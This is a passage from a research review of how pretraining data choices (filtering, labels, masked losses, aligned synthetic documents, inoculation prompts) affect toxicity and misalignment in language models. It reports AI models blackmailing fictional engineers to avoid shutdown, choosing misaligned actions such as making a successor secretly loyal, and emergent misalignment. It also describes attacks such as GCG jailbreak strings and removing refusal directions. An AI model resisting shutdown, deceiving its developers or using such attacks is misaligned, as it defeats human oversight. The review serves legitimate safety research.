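| Hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Most of the filters aimed at harmful text removed sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men, although with Perspective the difference was negligible. Some of the imbalance reflects the filters' purpose, since the most common occupation among the Western women in sentences these filters flagged was pornographic actor. The count covers only people well known enough to be in the database, and it leaves out words for whole communities, which filters might treat quite differently.

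The last filter in the table selects for quality and removed men more often. It cannot replace a toxicity filter, because it let through about 90 per cent of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters raised their models' toxic output by 7 to 11 per cent, perhaps because such filters favour books, which contain a lot of strong language.

These imbalances could affect control as well as fairness. Mussmann and colleagues found that harmless examples resembling the target were especially useful for training a classifier. If a filter deletes harmless sentences about a group along with the abusive ones, the model has fewer examples from which to learn to distinguish mentions of the group from hostility towards it. Steering the model away from abuse might then also steer it away from mentioning the group. Nobody appears to have tested this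 by pretraining models with and without the harmless sentences.

### When ignorance helps

Like *Deep Ignorance*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The refusal experiment suggests, more specifically, that a model's ignorance of a subject helps when the developer wants the same response to the entire subject and the subject has its own vocabulary. The model then needs only a coarse category, which it can form from unfamiliarity alone.

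Many real policies need finer distinctions. A developer may want a model to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus spread more easily, or to help defend a network but not attack one. If the filter has removed all virology or computer security from the training data, the model can't tell the acceptable requests from the harmful ones, just as the small filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. It would have to refuse both or answer both badly.

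For such cases, Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Most of the effect of filtering comes from the early part of pretraining. In their tests, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. The company could therefore filter from the start and add the removed material late in training to produce the trusted version, instead of training a second model from scratch. This arrangement relies on restricting access, so it works only if the full model's weights stay private.

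Removing harmful text from the training data is also a poor safeguard when a model processes text that other people supply. A model without knowledge of pathogens may summarise a dangerous paper for a user without detecting the danger, so a developer would need another system, such as a separate classifier trained on harmful examples, to check the model's inputs and outputs.

Toxicity meets neither condition for useful ignorance, since it has no subject or vocabulary of its own. Filtering still lowers a model's default toxicity, which may be enough for a developer who plans little further training. But in the Olmo-1B experiment, the models that had seen some toxic text ended up less toxic after preference training. Rathi and Radford expect their own results to extend to text about misbehaving AI, but their explanation makes that seem doubtful, because a model trained without stories of deceptive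 machines would still have read a great deal about deceptive people.

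## Pretraining runs with text about misbehaving AI

A model trained on many accounts of AI systems lying or resisting shutdown may do the same once post-training trains it to act as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means acting on aims that conflict with those of the people in charge. They take the term from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), a post by the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner regards the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

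*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic traced this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by training on new stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments behave well and explain why. Every Claude model released since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This doesn't show that text portraying AI as evil caused the blackmail, because the new stories might have helped regardless of the cause. To test that, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their training text about AI.

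### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained such models, with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model had 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, followed by 50 billion of midtraining, a last stage of base-model training that uses longer and higher-quality documents. The four main versions were:

- an unfiltered model, trained on web text as it stood;
- a filtered model, trained on the same text without most of its discussion of AI;
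- a model trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action;
- a model trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action.

The artificial documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens in both stages. They included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

The filter was deliberately broad. It dropped any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI. The filtered model therefore shows the effect of training on little text about AI of any kind, rather than of removing only the bad examples.

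To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the training documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the training text.

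The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. It also includes models that saw the artificial documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The post-trained models received no system prompt, the standing instruction that usually precedes a conversation.

| Training text about AI | Base model, matched | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
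|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

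The base models' results mostly fit the worry. The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, and adding aligned examples reduced such choices much further. Adding misaligned examples throughout training had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 45 to 51 per cent on the matched scenarios and not at all on the held-out ones. Random answers would be misaligned half the time, so a model at either rate has little preference.

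### The reversal after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations followed by DPO. Before post-training, the model with misaligned examples throughout its training did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on the matched scenarios. Afterwards it did better, at 27 per cent against 35. It also did better than the filtered model, but much worse than the model trained on aligned examples.

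The same ranking held on both sets of scenarios and under all four system prompts. When the prompt told the models they were AI assistants, the rates on the matched scenarios were 27 per cent for the model with misaligned examples, 31 for the filtered model and 41 for the unfiltered one.

Extreme scores often move back towards the average, which could explain part of the improvement on the matched scenarios. It can't explain the results on the held-out scenarios, because the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned examples both started at 40 per cent, and post-training lowered the first by 10 points and the second by 21.

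The 4chan experiment found the same kind of reversal for toxicity. Tice and colleagues suggest that both reversals may occur because post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model learned early. They did not test this by looking inside the models, but they have released the weights, so other researchers could check whether misaligned examples gave deception a clearer direction inside the models.

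Both the aligned and the misaligned documents explain why the AI rejected the other option, so even the misaligned ones describe the good option and the reasons for and against it. Training on them may therefore give a model practice in telling the good option from the bad one, and post-training may only have to reverse its preference. Crude stories about murderous robots might not provide that practice.

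The model with misaligned examples throughout became substantially less misaligned on the matched scenarios before post-training began, which makes the result harder to interpret. The change happened during about the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers did not expect this and found no obvious error in their set-up. Midtraining was also when the models first received many multiple-choice questions, so some of the change might reflect better understanding of the test format, but nobody has established the cause.

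### Why late examples left lasting harm

The models that saw misaligned examples only late in training were far more misaligned as base models. After post-training, they were still about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model.

Yet post-training lowered the late models' rates on the matched scenarios by 23 and 28 points, about as much as the 24-point drop for the model that had seen misaligned examples throughout. If a strong response to post-training is a sign of greater control, all three models showed it. The late models still ended with higher rates because they had started much higher.

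Early exposure may have worked better because hundreds of billions of tokens of other text followed most of the bad examples. That text could have weakened the model's tendency to imitate the examples while leaving it able to recognise the behaviour they described. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing, because the early model saw about 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents and the late ones only 500 million.

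Less bad text is not always safer. The documents added late in training made up about 0.1 per cent of all training tokens, a tenth of the share in the early model, but did more damage. In the run that added them at the very end, they made up half of the final billion tokens. The share of bad text in the last stage before post-training may matter more than its share of the whole corpus.

Adding aligned examples late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The model trained on them only at the very end made misaligned choices 15 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on them from the start. Oddly, the model trained on them only in midtraining did worse, at 24 per cent.

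### Describing misconduct without endorsing it

The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned option and then rejects it. The best model in the study therefore learned a good deal about deception and power-seeking, but from examples that ended in refusal. The filtered model learned little about either, which Tice and colleagues suggest is why it did worse.

For models pretrained on the aligned documents, filtering out ordinary web discussion of bad AI made little difference after post-training. Without a system prompt, the model trained on the filtered corpus made misaligned choices 16 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Under the other three prompts, the filtered version did slightly better.

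It is less clear whether the aligned documents reduce misaligned choices because they include the rejected option. The researchers also tried more general stories about good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these reduced misaligned choices far less. Such stories seldom involve a high-stakes temptation, but they also contain much more plot and scenery and resemble the test scenarios much less, so any of these differences could explain the weaker effect. A cleaner experiment would compare the same aligned documents with and without the passages about the rejected option.

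Another study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), suggests that examples matter more than general descriptions. The researchers trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then post-trained them on demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. In the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 per cent. The improvement shrank when they replaced the documents that showed models obeying those two rules with descriptions of the same length.

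### How much weight the result can bear

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so their error bars show how much the answers vary with the wording of the question (usually one or two points) but not how much they would vary between training runs. An 8-point gap between two models could therefore be partly luck, even though it is much larger than the error bars. Consistent results across prompts don't rule this out, because every prompt tests the same two models.

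Differences among other models are another reason for caution. On the matched scenarios, with no system prompt, the post-trained Llama 2 7B made misaligned choices 44 per cent of the time and OLMo 3 7B did so 15 per cent of the time. Ordinary differences in how models are trained can evidently matter as much as the documents that Tice and colleagues added.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from working for hours as an AI agent with a real opportunity to deceive. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore recognisable, and a model could pass the test by knowing which answer people want.

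The post-training also matched the test poorly, because its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. This may be why the models trained on aligned examples became slightly worse after post-training. Safety training aimed at deception might give the model trained on misaligned examples a larger advantage, or it might bring all the models down to the same low rate and leave no advantage.

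Baines and colleagues show how strongly well-aimed post-training can affect a model's behaviour. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only talked to them would have missed the change.

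By the same logic, a few well-chosen examples might remove the harm from misaligned text seen late in pretraining. A few post-training examples that happened to reward bad conduct might also remove the benefit of good text. But not all further training has this effect. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless code and multiple-choice questions, the models largely kept their rates of misalignment.

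### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start to endorse extremist politics. If pretraining on stories about bad AI teaches a model a villainous character that fine-tuning can bring out, such stories might make emergent misalignment more likely.

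Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and neither exposure to misconduct nor filtering nor aligned examples made a model consistently more resistant. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model that had trained on aligned examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

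Researchers disagree about whether such characters are involved. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the behaviour in four models to internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, while other adjustments brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The web documents most closely related to these features were often stories about villains and domination. This gives the exposure argument some support, since developers can suppress a feature that a model has learned from villains.

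However, fine-tuning on those same human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on their content did. A story about a villain may therefore teach a model what misconduct looks like without making the model adopt it, whereas an answer in the assistant's own voice trains the behaviour much more directly.

By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that how far misalignment spreads depends mainly on how similar a test question is to the fine-tuning data. The closer the two were in the original model's activations, the more malicious the answers became, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73. The paper also found no single direction for misalignment that worked across different fine-tuned models. If this is right, removing villains from the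 pretraining data would do little to prevent relapses, and giving the model a clean direction for villainy would not help much in controlling them.

How a text frames misconduct can matter even when the facts stay the same. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. Training on documents that broke the link between such cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment.

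### Varying the bad examples in pretraining

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether bad examples in pretraining make later misalignment spread further. Using ordinary language would have meant pretraining many large models, so the researchers used GPT-2-small and an artificial language. Each task in this language has two valid answers. In one task, the model receives a sequence of steps and can answer with either the first step or the last. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful.

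They pretrained four models in which 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 per cent of the examples had the misaligned answer. They then trained every model to give the aligned answer in all tasks and subject areas. Finally, they gave each model eight short training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one area, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers everywhere else.

When fine-tuning used the easiest task, the rate elsewhere was between 15 and 18 per cent whatever the pretraining mixture. With the hardest task, it rose from about 7 per cent in the model with the fewest misaligned examples to about 15 per cent in the model with the most. Fine-tuning also had a stronger effect on the hard task itself in the models with more misaligned examples, but this doesn't account for the whole increase, because the rate elsewhere also rose from 20 to 37 per cent of the rate on the task and area used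 for fine-tuning.

Askin and colleagues suggest that for hard tasks, a model needs to see the misaligned answers in pretraining to build the representations that let them spread. This complicates the exposure argument, because the same general representation that lets a developer suppress a behaviour everywhere could let a small amount of bad fine-tuning bring it back everywhere.

The result may not apply to realistic amounts of harmful text, because even the lowest amount tested was nearly a third of the examples, and no model was trained without any. The artificial answers also lack associations like the one between fraud and cruelty, and Askin and colleagues leave open whether natural language would show the same pattern.

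### Adding a good character's response to harmful text

The experiments so far added documents showing how an AI behaves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the harmful text already in a web corpus and inserted short comments by a character with good values. It added no stories about misbehaving AI, but it tested whether learning from harmful documents contributes to the method's benefit.

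A classifier marked 5.5 per cent of the tokens as belonging to harmful documents. The researchers added a first-person reflection to each of these documents and to a similar amount of harmless text. Each reflection commented on the preceding passage based on a written list of principles, and a special marker separated it from the document. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up about half a per cent of the training data. Post-training then taught the model to answer users as the character who speaks in the reflections.

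The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, the model with reflections from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Neither filtering out the harmful documents nor adding reflections only at the end of pretraining gave a similar gain. The gain also depended on post-training in the character's voice. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gain was only about 2 points.

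Every version with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. This fits the experiment by Tice and colleagues, where late training on aligned documents was often enough, but the results on the dilemmas suggest that some values take longer to instil.

In the most relevant comparison, which used the smaller models, one version saw the harmful documents and was trained to produce the reflections, but not to predict the documents themselves. It followed the principles hardly better than an ordinary model and resisted jailbreaks only slightly better. Adding reflections to only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, also weakened the benefit. Predicting harmful text therefore seems to have helped the model learn how the character responds to it, as long as the model also saw how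 the character responds to ordinary text. This is a single comparison on smaller models, which generally benefited less from the method.

The researchers also simulated an attacker with access to the weights by removing the direction in the activations that produces refusals. This destroyed resistance to jailbreaks in every model, and the models with reflections lost the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that better training may give a model a sharper representation of harmful behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. The models with early reflections kept their lead on the moral dilemmas, so the attack weakened their values less than their refusals.

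## Pretraining runs that keep harmful text but change how it is learned

Other researchers label harmful text, rewrite it, or change how training rewards the model for predicting it, instead of adding a character's comments. They all want a model that recognises harmful text without producing it by default. In the logistic model of rare events, this would mean learning an accurate slope without the inflated intercept.

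### Labelling toxic text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested two kinds of label. They split a corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API. About 4 per cent scored 0.5 or more. They put a label in front of nine-tenths of these, and of many passages that scored below 0.1. The first method, MEDA, uses a number as the label, such as "toxicity: 0.5", and the second, INST, uses a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post." The model then trains on everything in the usual way. When someone uses the model, the developer puts the label for non-toxic text in front of the prompt.

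The researchers had models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters continue each test prompt 25 times, and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. INST reduced this share by 61 per cent on average and MEDA by 54 per cent, while replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by only 17 per cent. But nearly all of INST's benefit depended on having the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was about 54 percentage points smaller, so the model's default behaviour had hardly changed.

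Suppose that 4 per cent of a corpus is toxic, and that a classifier used to label the text catches nine-tenths of the toxic part while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless part. About 0.4 per cent of the text labelled harmless is then toxic. A model that matched its training data perfectly would produce toxic text about a tenth as often when given the harmless label as it would if trained without labels. If the classifier caught only half of the toxic text, the rate would be about 2 per cent, half the original. Filtering with the same classifier would give the same rates, because the model would learn from the same unflagged text.

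The large gap between INST and filtering probably comes partly from the thresholds. The filter kept every passage that scored below 0.5, while the harmless label went only to passages below 0.1, about a third of the corpus. A filter set at 0.1 would have discarded the other two-thirds. With labels, a developer can ask the model for text like the cleanest third, and the model still learns from the rest.

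The experiment provides much weaker evidence that labels improve recognition. On tests of detecting offensive text, INST did 1.3 per cent better than ordinary training, and filtering did 2.5 per cent better. At 8.3 billion parameters, both did about 12 per cent better than ordinary training. Recognition got worse only when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, which reduced it by 8 per cent.

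In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence in the training data and put a special "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both the markers and the sentences. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. In models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also preserved performance on language tests better than the other methods they tried. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

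They also tested when to introduce the labels. Some models trained on unlabelled text first and switched to labelled text after half or nine-tenths of the training data. These models always did worse than those with labels from the start. On avoiding leaks of personal information, for example, where lower scores are better, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. This is evidence against training a model on unlabelled bad text and correcting it later, at least with the same labels and in models this small.

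Attackers could still get bad output from the labelled models. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to elicit it, building on the most successful prompts in each round. The responses were still getting worse after ten rounds.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with new text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and prepared the data as follows:

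1. Two classifiers score each web document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. A language model rewrites documents that score 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. One web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. Documents that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker refuses and explains why.
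4. The language model turns these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
5. In harmful text, a special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" appears at random positions, amounting to 5 per cent of the length.

The tag allows a different way of generating text, called safe beam search. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most probable ones. The safe version also checks how likely the model is to produce the unsafe tag next after each candidate. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 20, 8, 1 and 0.5 per cent, the search drops the first two, even if they read best. The test is relative, so two candidates would still pass if all four were dangerous.

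To compare the ingredients, the researchers gave every model the same instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
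| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone did slightly worse than leaving the text as it was, but the 5-point gap between the two models could be partly chance, and the filter was strict enough to remove even mildly sensitive documents. Adding rewritten documents, refusals and moral education had a clearer effect. Together they lowered the rate by almost 24 points, without the model seeing the original harmful text. Maini and colleagues did not add the same material to the unfiltered corpus, so their experiment can't show whether the originals would have helped or hurt.

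The timing of the tags also mattered. When they appeared only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30 per cent of harmful requests. Tagging 5 per cent of positions worked better than tagging 3 or 10 per cent. Prabhumoye and colleagues instead varied the share of the corpus labelled as harmless. INST kept improving up to 31 per cent, the highest share they tried, while MEDA did best at 17 per cent. The best number of tags therefore seems to depend on the format.

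### When to begin

The experiments in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same data but introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and tags at different times. These entered at the start, after 20 per cent of the 600 billion tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text.

With ordinary sampling, where the model picks each token from the ten most probable, starting after 20 or 60 per cent gave the safest models before and after instruction training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent was best. With safe beam search, starting immediately was best at all three stages.

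The models' activations suggest why. Probes separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in the models trained with tags from the start. Safe beam search uses this distinction through the tag's probability. Ordinary sampling does not use the tag, so a clearer distinction may not change the output. Similarly, in the 4chan experiment, the model with the better probe results was not the least toxic. A clear internal representation seems to help mainly when some part of the system uses it.

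The pattern changed again when the researchers attacked the models with GCG, an automatic method for finding strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Under safe beam search, the models with delayed starts resisted these strings much better than the one with an immediate start. A developer who chose the starting point by testing on ordinary harmful requests would therefore have chosen badly for this attack.

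Models that started on the new material earlier also saw more of it. The amount can't fully explain the differences in safety, because safety did not rise steadily with it, but it may affect other abilities. The model that never saw the new material answered 6.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model that saw it from the start. Filtering evidently removed some ordinary knowledge, which the rewritten documents may have restored.

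### Reading harmful text without practising it

A labelled model still learns to write toxic text, because it trains on predicting every toxic word. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the loss instead. Their method, SLUNG, leaves harmful tokens in the text but does not reward the model for predicting them. The loss for a document is

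L = −Σ [rᵢ f(xᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) log p(xᵢ)]

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the earlier tokens, and rᵢ is 1 if a classifier flagged the token and 0 otherwise. In the masked version, f(xᵢ) = 0, so the model isn't trained to predict flagged tokens. In the unlikelihood version, f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ)), which penalises the model for assigning probability to flagged tokens.

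Take the five-token text "Calling him scum was cruel", with "scum" flagged. Suppose that the model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the ordinary loss is

2.30 + 1.61 + 3.00 + 0.92 + 2.30 = 10.13

The masked loss leaves out the third term and totals 7.13. The unlikelihood loss replaces it with −log 0.95 = 0.05 and totals 7.18. The next table shows how the third term changes if the model assigns "scum" a higher or lower probability.

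| Treatment of "scum" | Probability 0.5% | Probability 5% | Probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 5.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training raises the probability of "scum", unlikelihood training lowers it, and masking does neither. In all three cases, the model must still predict "cruel", which is much more likely after "scum" than after "friend", so the model can lower its loss by representing what "scum" means. This only works if the text after an insult reacts to it, so a masked model would learn very little from a page of insults with no reply.

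Rathi and Radford used the same masking to remove medical knowledge, but they compared it with a model trained on all the medical text. Wang and colleagues started from Olmo-1B, whose training data had already been heavily filtered for toxicity. They replaced about 5 per cent of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. These documents contained 212 million tokens, only about a sixth of which were in sentences that the classifier rated as definitely toxic.

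Ordinary training on these documents made the model's output much more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of that increase, and probes detected toxic comments better from their activations than from those of the ordinarily trained model. This advantage remained after instruction training. When the researchers raised the amount of Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a shorter run, detection kept improving with masking, and toxic output rose much less than with ordinary training.

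This is the clearest evidence that a model can get better at recognising toxic text without becoming more likely to produce it. It also bears on whether harmless forum posts could have produced the benefit in the 4chan experiment. When Wang and colleagues trained one model on only the non-toxic sentences from the Reddit documents, its recognition did not improve, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary, at least for recognition. But they didn't steer their models or train them on preferences against toxicity, so they haven't shown that better recognition made the models easier to control.

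The result is also in some tension with Minder and colleagues' finding that a model hardly benefited from harmful documents unless it was trained to predict them. However, the two experiments measured different things. A probe only has to detect a distinction, while a model following a set of principles has to act on it.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-1B on facts about invented authors and flagged the authors' names. The model with ordinary training used a name in 34.3 per cent of its answers, and the masked model did so in 4.1 per cent, often writing "he" or "she" instead. The masked model got 20.8 per cent of answers fully right, compared with 28.2 per cent for ordinary training and 3.5 per cent for the original model. Masking therefore separated the names from the other facts well, but it led to fewer fully correct answers than ordinary training, even with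 perfectly accurate labels.

### Penalising the most influential tokens

A classifier flags text that looks toxic, but other text may also teach a model to be toxic. Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, a conference paper from 2025, instead chose tokens by their estimated effect on the model. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted slightly more. Each token's score is

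S = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

The vector ∇L describes how training on the token changes the weights. The vector g_toxic describes which weight changes would make toxic continuations more likely, and g_safe does the same for harmless continuations. The matrix H accounts for the curvature of the loss. Subtracting g_safe matters because training on common words such as "the" makes all kinds of text more likely.

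The method first trains a model normally and scores every token in its corpus. It then selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents that contain the most, until the selection makes up 2 per cent of the corpus. Finally, it trains a new model with the sign of the loss reversed for those tokens. In the five-token example, "scum" would contribute −3.00 instead of +3.00. If the model lowered the word's probability from 5 to 0.5 per cent, this term would fall to −5.30. The reversed loss therefore still strongly lowers the probability of a word that is already unlikely, whereas the unlikelihood loss has almost no further effect.

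Coalson and colleagues compared several methods on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Method | Toxic at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 43.3% |
| Filtering toxic documents | 35.7% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% |

The classifier that chose the toxic examples behind the scores also judged the output. With a different classifier, designed for subtler abuse, IF-Guide's rate was 23.0 per cent and filtering's was 41.0 per cent, a smaller but still large advantage. The model also became less fluent, as its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Using the method only in later fine-tuning raised perplexity by at most 6.5 per cent.

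The researchers found that the middle layers of the model trained with IF-Guide almost never favoured toxic words, while the model trained with DPO favoured them nearly as much as the original did until the last three layers. They take this to mean that IF-Guide's model never learned toxic representations, but another of their tests makes that hard to accept. They computed a toxicity direction and shifted the last layer's activations along it. Shifting towards toxicity had no effect, but shifting away from it made virtually every set of continuations toxic, which was far worse than anything the original model did. The model had apparently learned very well which words to avoid, and the shift made it prefer them. Someone with access to the weights could do the same.

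Coalson and colleagues found a strong effect on the model's production of toxic text. They did not test whether the model could recognise toxic text that a user supplied, so it is unclear whether their method reduces the model's understanding of such text.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, apply a similar idea after pretraining. They add a system prompt to the fine-tuning data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt after training. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each training example, the model learned to write in capitals but answered later questions in English.

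They suggest that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising. Suppose that the model normally gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1 per cent, but 90 per cent when the prompt asks for Spanish. The loss is 6.9 without the prompt and 0.1 with it. With the prompt in place, making the model speak Spanish everywhere would therefore reduce the loss very little.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training spreads to unrelated behaviour. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread from three datasets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, which supports the explanation. It is also supported by an experiment in which a model was first taught that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You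 are Bob" then worked about as well as one asking for Spanish. A matching prompt for "Alice", who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

However, Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring the behaviour back fairly easily, including one that merely described the code the model writes.

### When the context returns

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how easily this can happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when up to 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming 22.3 per cent of the time.

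In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When someone was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the person was bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples helped but did not solve the problem. After 10,000 of them, a model trained on insecure code still misbehaved about ten times as often with the Python prompt as without it, although the rate had fallen to 0.41 per cent.

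Inoculation can even strengthen the link between a behaviour and a context. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this answer in most of the ten runs, but using the same prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. The model seems to have responded more to the familiar words than to their meaning.

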